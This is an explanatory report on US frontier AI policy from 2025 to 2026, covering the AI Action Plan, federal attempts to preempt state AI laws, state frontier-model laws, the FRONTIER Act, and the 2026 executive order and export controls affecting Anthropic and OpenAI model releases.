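In a passage about open models, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". That position is incompatible with any licensing scheme and with the veto in Romney's bill.

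The company in the earlier example trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and found that it gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. Under Biden's order, it had to tell the Commerce Department. Under the plan, it could choose to let CAISI test the model and share the results with it. The company could then release the model unchanged, or publish its weights, without breaking any rule in the plan. If the government acted on the DNA recommendations, the novice might have more trouble getting the pathogen's DNA. The plan therefore puts the barrier at the point of getting the DNA, where it would also stop a novice who got the same help from a foreign model or a textbook. A second barrier at the model itself would still have caught some people who got around the first.

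The White House left one opening for stronger rules by suggesting that regulators "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. A medical regulator might, for example, require test results before approving an AI diagnostic tool. This would cover particular uses of AI, but not the release of a general-purpose model.

The plan proposed one condition for frontier developers, which concerned bias. The government would buy large language models only from developers who ensured their systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan thus used federal contracts to keep the promise Vance had made in Paris. The White House could have attached a safety condition to the same contracts, such as a CAISI test before purchase, but did not.

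### The three executive orders

Trump signed three orders with the plan, which Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* lists:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.
- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* sped up environmental reviews for large data centers and their power supplies, and opened federal land to them.
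- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* created a program to help companies sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

On the day he released the plan, Trump signed three executive orders that gave legal force to its parts on bias, data center construction and exports. None of the orders dealt with dangerous abilities in frontier models, and the parts of the plan on risk remained recommendations.

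### What agencies had done by late 2026

The most thorough check on the plan is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. It looked for public evidence of progress on each of the plan's 103 recommendations up to August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed seven and partly carried out 54, and work was in progress on another nine. The remaining 33 could not be verified from public information, though some may be under way in secret, especially in defense and intelligence.

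According to the Wilson Center, agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, and worse on those that required money from Congress, construction or agreement with other governments. OSTP asked the public about burdensome federal rules in September 2025. The export program had received 78 applications by August 2026, but the Commerce Department had not named any chosen packages.

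Progress on the risk measures was uneven:

| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Evaluate models from adversary countries | CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and April 2026, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Evaluate American frontier models | CAISI continued under voluntary agreements, mostly out of public view |
| Write security standards for AI data centers | NIST had published a first draft on threats and weaknesses by August 2026 |
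| Replace voluntary attestation in DNA screening with enforcement | No government-wide replacement by August 27, 2026 |
| Help DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers | No public mechanism by August 27, 2026 |

The failure on DNA screening is the most serious one in the table. The 2024 framework still relied on suppliers attesting that they screened their orders, which was the weakness the White House had set out to fix. Trump had already ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework. The recommendation needed no new technology and had little organized opposition, so a dispute about AI is unlikely to explain the delay.

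CAISI's evaluations were the plan's strongest result. They inform the country about AI risk but do little to reduce it unless they change decisions, and the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the findings when they bought AI systems or protected critical infrastructure.

The White House had also recommended hiring leading AI researchers at CAISI and other agencies. In practice, the center lost two directors in 2026.

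### Praise and criticism

The White House collected praise for the plan from business, archived by The American Presidency Project. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its focus on removing roadblocks. The collection leaves out critics. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) at Andreessen Horowitz welcomed a shift from "pause AI" to winning the race. The plan was more enthusiastic about AI than Biden's order, but the government had never had a policy of pausing AI.

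Some people who worried about severe risks found more in the plan than they had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, called his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He disliked the plan's talk of a race but approved of most of its concrete proposals. Anthropic was encouraged by the plan's support for safety testing and noted that many of the recommendations resembled its own submission. The White House did keep CAISI and its role in testing, and proposed classified computing and a channel for sharing threat information, as Anthropic had asked.

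The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic persuaded anyone, because the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had also asked for a large research effort on reliable and secure AI and for the government to be able to evaluate American and foreign models.

The plan did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and the company still called for strict export controls and for standards that would make developers more open about their work. Earlier that July, Nvidia had announced that the government would let it resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Anthropic had wanted to restrict. The plan called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment but did not mention the H20.

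Critics on the left said the plan favored industry. More than 90 labor, environmental, consumer and civil rights groups endorsed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which accused the White House of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules. They had good evidence on data centers, where the White House wanted to loosen environmental reviews, and on discrimination, which it wanted NIST to mention less. The accusation fits the sections on frontier models less well, because the plan did not remove a safety duty from developers. Trump had already ended the reporting requirement in January.

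The more accurate criticism is that the plan relied on voluntary cooperation for everything it wanted from developers. That was reasonable while the leading companies were willing to have their models tested, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all said they were. But the White House did not say what it would do if a company refused, or if one learned of a serious danger and released its model anyway.

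A year after the plan's release, Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that its emphasis on national security looked prescient after rapid advances in AI's cyber abilities, but that the White House's response had "veered from that policy document". The June export letter on two Anthropic models had already overridden a choice the plan would have left to the developer.

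## Why did the federal government try to block state AI laws?

By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration was asking frontier developers only for voluntary cooperation, but the states could still regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because little federal regulation was left, the administration could now reduce the rules on AI companies more by stopping the states than by removing the remaining federal rules.

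Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Trump's allies in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws through legislation. After the Senate refused, the administration turned to grants, lawsuits and pressure on state legislators. By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law, and the administration had won no court ruling against a state AI law. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models.

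### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that contained much of Trump's agenda. The ban would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws, including existing ones, that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

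The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no because of it, which would have defeated the bill.

Republicans used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state laws involves no spending, so Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on a grant. States could share $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure only if they paused their AI rules for ten years. He attached the money to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. An even split would have given each state $10 million of the new money, but critics feared that the wording also put a state's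 existing share of the $42 billion at risk.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and child safety laws, but she withdrew her support a day later because the exceptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue" burden on AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

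Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban after his deal collapsed. Still, several Republicans disliked both federal AI rules and a federal ban on state rules.

### From grants to lawsuits

Three weeks later, in the AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not define "AI regulatory climate" or "prudent laws".

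Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption that autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI. He gave his officials several jobs:

- The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, for example because they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with federal rules.
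- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that required AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that compelled disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with onerous laws would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Agencies would also consider conditions on other grants.
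- The FTC would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require altered outputs, and the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard.
- Trump's advisers would draft a preemption bill that left alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

The order could not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, immediately wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Biden had faced the same limit on licensing. Trump therefore needed judges to agree with his lawyers and states to value federal money more than their laws.

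### What the order achieved

The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Its best-known target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies that made or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Trump had singled out the law in his order, arguing that it might force models to produce false results. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court.

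Colorado rewrote the law before any judge ruled. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. In EPIC's view, it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration can claim some credit, but Polis had asked legislators to revise the original act when he signed it in 2024, and they had since postponed it once.

On July 1, 2026, a year after the Senate vote, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commissioners argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal. The theory is also weak because implied preemption usually requires a federal rule that conflicts with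 the state's, and Congress had written no scheme for regulating AI. Judges also do not have to follow an agency's policy statement.

White House pressure worked better in Utah, where the legislature was friendly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which applied to developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue of at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

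HB 286 was a disclosure bill with no licensing requirement. Officials who call such a bill unfixable are objecting to nearly any binding state rule for frontier developers. That leaves little room for the "prudent laws" mentioned in the action plan. Fiefia's voters were less worried about the bill. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce it.

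The funding threat is harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast describes the bar on leftover broadband money but names no state that had lost any by late November 2026. Even if the government never withholds money, a threat can affect legislators who have to weigh a bill against a grant.

On October 13 the Justice Department merged the short-lived task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also handles crimes involving AI and foreign misuse of American technology, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force took over the old one's cases and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, so it could still challenge state laws, though its lawyers now have many other duties.

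### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Three states regulated frontier developers directly.

On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53, a milder law by the same author. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

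In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law dropped that ban and was much closer to California's. Even the original version would have let companies judge the risk themselves, without needing a licence, and the state could have sued only afterward.

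Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 and added independent audits.

| State measure | Status in late 2026 | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
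| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Disclose safety practices, report incidents, undergo independent audits |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in 2026 | It would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days |

None of the four gives officials the power to approve a model before its release. The states had in effect revived the reporting requirement that Trump ended in January 2025, and gone beyond it by making companies publish much of the information. Under Biden, companies reported to the Commerce Department in confidence.

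Suppose the company from the earlier sections earns more than $500 million a year and sells its model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in California. Its tests show that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, though it may remove details that would endanger the public. It may release the model the same day. But if its published framework promises not to release a model with this ability, releasing it would break the law.

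A company that abandoned its July 2023 voluntary commitments risked only embarrassment. SB 53 makes similar promises enforceable, but each company writes its own, so its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague.

### The case for a single national rule

Trump's order, as quoted by the law firm Lathrop GPM, warned that "a patchwork of 50 different regimes" would be hardest on start-ups. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

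CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example at a panel on December 1, 2026. Some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages, while others restrict collecting the personal information it would need to do so. He warned that small services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

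The argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because their thresholds exempt a typical start-up. These laws also overlap heavily. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary deadline, and can report much the same facts to both states.

The interstate commerce argument is better. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and building a separate version for California would rarely be profitable. The largest states can therefore set rules for companies and customers elsewhere who cannot vote there. That is a reasonable argument for Congress to act, but it doesn't give the Justice Department an easy case. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pigs' living space, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The Court declined to strike down a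 state law merely because it affects business elsewhere, when the law treats local and outside companies alike, as SB 53 does.

The third argument concerns China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped write a House proposal, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Publishing a safety framework takes little time compared with training a frontier model, so it is hard to see how the existing state laws would make America lose its lead. State licensing could, because if several states each had to approve a model, the slowest would determine when it could be released nationwide, but no state has passed a licensing law.

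### The case against

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium could point out that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws it wanted to suspend. The federal reporting requirement was already gone, so for ten years a developer that learned of a serious danger would have had no state or federal duty to tell anyone, except under general laws such as those on fraud.

This objection united people who disagree on much else. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a shorter freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court to get state measures struck down. In late September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a federal framework that requires safety testing and incident reports, and to promise not to preempt the states, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News*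 (2026).

Fiefia also defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress could copy. That has already happened to some extent, since the main federal bill uses much the same tools as SB 53. But Fiefia conceded that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the subject of the frontier laws and of his own bill. Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict in the ordinary way.

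Schruers said the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and did not defend preemption for its own sake. If Congress passed a strong federal law, much of the disagreement about frontier models would disappear. But states that give up their laws first have to trust Congress to replace them, and Congress failed to pass even a voluntary-standards bill in 2024.

### The FRONTIER Act

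On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bills on the AI Safety Institute, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would combine preemption with binding federal rules.

Their draft combined federal duties on transparency and incident reporting with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could displace all three state frontier laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the draft because it would bar states from passing even light rules. The White House had been sceptical of any approach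 that placed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Public Knowledge now supported it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains its tiers, in which each larger developer also has the duties of the smaller ones:

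- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model's abilities, uses and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit of its compliance.
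- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its precautions were adequate, at least every six months.

The Commerce Department would license the verification organizations, not the models. A developer could release a model without approval, whereas the Romney group's bill required developers to submit their test results to the government before release.

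The Secretary of Commerce could nonetheless stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

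If the company with the pathogen problem were in the largest tier, its verifier would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more to decide. A final order could add up to 90 days, so one round of findings could keep the model off the market for up to 135 days. The Secretary would need a new finding to continue. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

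Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption. It leaves open whether "new" means later than the federal law or additional to it, and California could argue that SB 53 is neither. However, Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

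On November 19, after elections that gave Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan proposed changing section 9 to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

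The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it expires with the old Congress in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. A floor would also deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Trump would have to sign any version that passed.

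The two versions would also treat state licensing differently. The July bill's definition of auditing includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" training or releasing a model, so the bill would probably have voided a state licence for frontier models. Under Trahan's floor, a state could argue that its licence was more protective and keep it.

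## Did the government come to control the release of new models in 2026?

While Congress and the states argued over preemption, the Trump administration gained influence over AI companies without a new law. In June and July 2026, federal officials influenced who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and when, by sending Anthropic an export control letter and making an informal request to OpenAI.

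This went against the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which left release decisions to developers. The administration kept calling its system voluntary, while critics said it amounted to licensing. The critics are right that companies could not safely ignore the government, but no rule required them to get approval before releasing a model in the United States.

### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

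In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

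Anthropic chose to hold the model back. But a less cautious company might soon build something similar, and federal policy gave officials no way to stop a release.

The White House drafted an executive order, which some officials publicly compared to an "FDA for AI". In late May it invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the order, then abruptly cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had already left his job as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

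Trump signed a nearly identical order within twelve days of the cancellation. The FDA comparison had never matched the text, since even the May draft ruled out mandatory licensing. The main change was that the government would get a new model 30 days before other outsiders, down from 90. That matters most to small companies. For the start-up in the earlier example, the cost of waiting would fall from $120 million to $40 million.

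### What Trump signed on June 2

Trump opened Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order concerns the government's own computer security. It also told the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

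Section 3 covers frontier models. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to do two things. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could:

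- ask the government whether a model it was developing passed the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen critical infrastructure.

A company could check a model against Biden's compute thresholds before training it. The NSA has to test a model's abilities, so it can't reach a firm answer until the model exists. The threshold it uses is classified, so companies also can't check for themselves whether a model crosses it.

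The 30 days run before a model is released to trusted partners, and public release comes later. Just Security pointed out that Trump neither defined "trusted partner" nor limited how long the partners could have exclusive access to a model. A developer and the government could in theory agree never to release it more widely.

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to require a licence, but they keep any power to restrict releases that they have under other laws, including export control law.

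Suppose the company from the earlier sections finishes a new model in the fall of 2026 and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks with little human help. The company asks the NSA about the model, and the NSA designates it. Officials study it for 30 days, and then a group of banks and power companies uses it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company can't tell its investors when the public launch will be, because Trump set no end date for that stage. The company could also skip the whole process and launch at once without violating the order.

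The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover a model whose main danger is that it gives a novice real help with a pathogen. In this respect Trump asked for less than Biden, whose reporting requirement covered biological weapons as well as hacking.

The Congressional Research Service identified other possible problems. Major developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the government would be collecting sensitive details about models in one place, which could attract hackers.

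Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had also criticized Biden's order, said the new one was not really voluntary and warned that officials could extend their control from security to the content of AI systems. Events in the next four weeks supported his doubts about whether the order was voluntary.

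### The letter of June 12

Soon after Trump signed the order, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, the company had shown the model to the government beforehand, much as the order envisaged.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that cited national security and told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Officials believed that users could get around Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks, while Anthropic considered the flaw minor.

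Commerce did not publicly explain its legal basis. Rozenshtein, writing three days later, thought the department had most likely sent an is-informed letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company at once, without public rulemaking. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", but how far it stretches depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling:

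| What Commerce might have controlled | How well export law supports it | Whom it would cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Well, since the weights are a piece of technology | Anthropic's foreign employees, but not ordinary users, because the weights stay on its servers |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks | Arguably, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users, but only for those outputs, unless Anthropic's filters don't work |
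| Any foreign use of the models | Doubtfully, since export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software | Every foreign user |

Only the last of these matches Anthropic's description of the letter. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover them.

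The letter also went further than Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, the only earlier attempt to control model weights through export law. That rule, which no company ever had to obey, would have let customers in Poland keep using an American model over the internet, but in June 2026 they lost access without warning.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship. HSF Kramer presumed that it did this to comply with the directive. A developer that can check nationality could comply with a similar directive without shutting off a model for Americans.

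Sacks, who had reportedly dismissed the May draft, defended the export controls. He said the administration had imposed them reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Others suspected that the June controls were motivated by a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit how the military could use its models, and the two were still fighting over the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

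None of this proves that Commerce acted in bad faith. Officials might have had sound evidence about Fable and also disliked its maker. But the department had published no standard for comparing Anthropic's models with its rivals', so it could not easily rebut the suspicion.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to open them to everyone that day, but instead gave access to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

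OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a limited preview at their request. Altman announced the change as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

OpenAI's wording does not make clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. Sharing the list with the government could mean that officials chose the names, could remove some, or only knew who was on it. The risk analysis firm RANE described the partners as entities "vetted by the federal government", which suggests that officials did more than receive the list.

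On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The government's request therefore delayed the public release by at least 12 days. That is much shorter than the 90-day review in Romney's 2024 bill, and probably a minor burden for a company of OpenAI's size.

The release of GPT-5.6 did not follow the process Trump had laid out in his June 2 order. The framework did not exist yet, and officials had until August to finish the classified threshold, so it isn't clear what standard, if any, they applied. The order called for the government to have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner did, but OpenAI's partners received GPT-5.6 while the government was still deciding about access for everyone else.

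No law obliged OpenAI to agree. But the government had shut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had reason to think the same could happen to GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that anyone made that threat to OpenAI directly. The company also had other reasons to cooperate, such as its contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems.

OpenAI did not want such reviews to become "the long-term default", according to RANE, but it did not oppose government evaluation itself. On the day Trump signed the order, it published a policy paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Altman had asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025. The mandatory tests his company wanted by mid-2026 could be imposed without requiring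 companies to get permission to release their models.

By July 18, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework almost on time. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

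The White House then kept it from the public. Classifying the hacking tests is easy to defend, because a published test would show attackers which abilities the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score well on it. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend, because the government could say how a company applies, how long each stage lasts and who counts as a trusted partner without revealing anything about hacking.

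In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Vance had warned in Paris about a very similar problem, rules that favor incumbents, but these rules came from his own administration.

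Staged access also suits closed models much better than open ones. A company that keeps the weights on its servers can start with 20 customers, add more later and end everyone's access if it has to. It can't take back weights it has published, so the June letter would have achieved little if anyone had been able to download Fable 5.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release.

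### Was this licensing?

Besides requiring approval in advance, a working licence system normally has a standard that applicants can read, penalties for ignoring it and a way to challenge a refusal. The three measures of 2026 compare as follows:

| Test | The voluntary framework | The letter to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | None | Apparently, before any foreign national could use the models | None |
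| Bar on release | None | For foreign nationals by law, for everyone in practice | None by law, but OpenAI waited |
| Public standard | None | None | None |
| Penalties | None | Fines and prison under export law | None for refusing, apart from the risk of an export letter |
| Appeal | No right that a court could enforce | Very limited | Nothing formal to appeal |

Only the letter to Anthropic had the force of a licence, and it covered two models for 18 days. It restricted only foreigners' access. A company that could verify citizenship might have lawfully kept selling to Americans, though it would have lost its foreign customers and perhaps some of its research staff. Under the system the Romney group proposed in April 2024, a company without a licence could not have released the model to anyone.

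The penalties come from outside the framework. A willful violation of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. In October, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company can still refuse to join, but the government might retaliate by immediately cutting off its foreign market.

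Companies have few ways to challenge the government. By its own terms, Trump's June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, though companies can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over losing access to Anthropic's models. The government lifted the controls within a week of the first reports of the case, which probably left the court with little to decide.

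Anthropic negotiated and got its models back in 18 days, while a lawsuit could easily have taken months. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperating might work better for other companies too. This helps explain how officials can hold a power with doubtful legal support, since the companies best placed to challenge it in court lose more money by fighting than by complying.

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case for calling this licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step amounted to a licensing regime but argued that together they did, because the administration now set the standards for new models and decided who got them early and when the public could have them. He considered the export controls an implicit threat to every future model.

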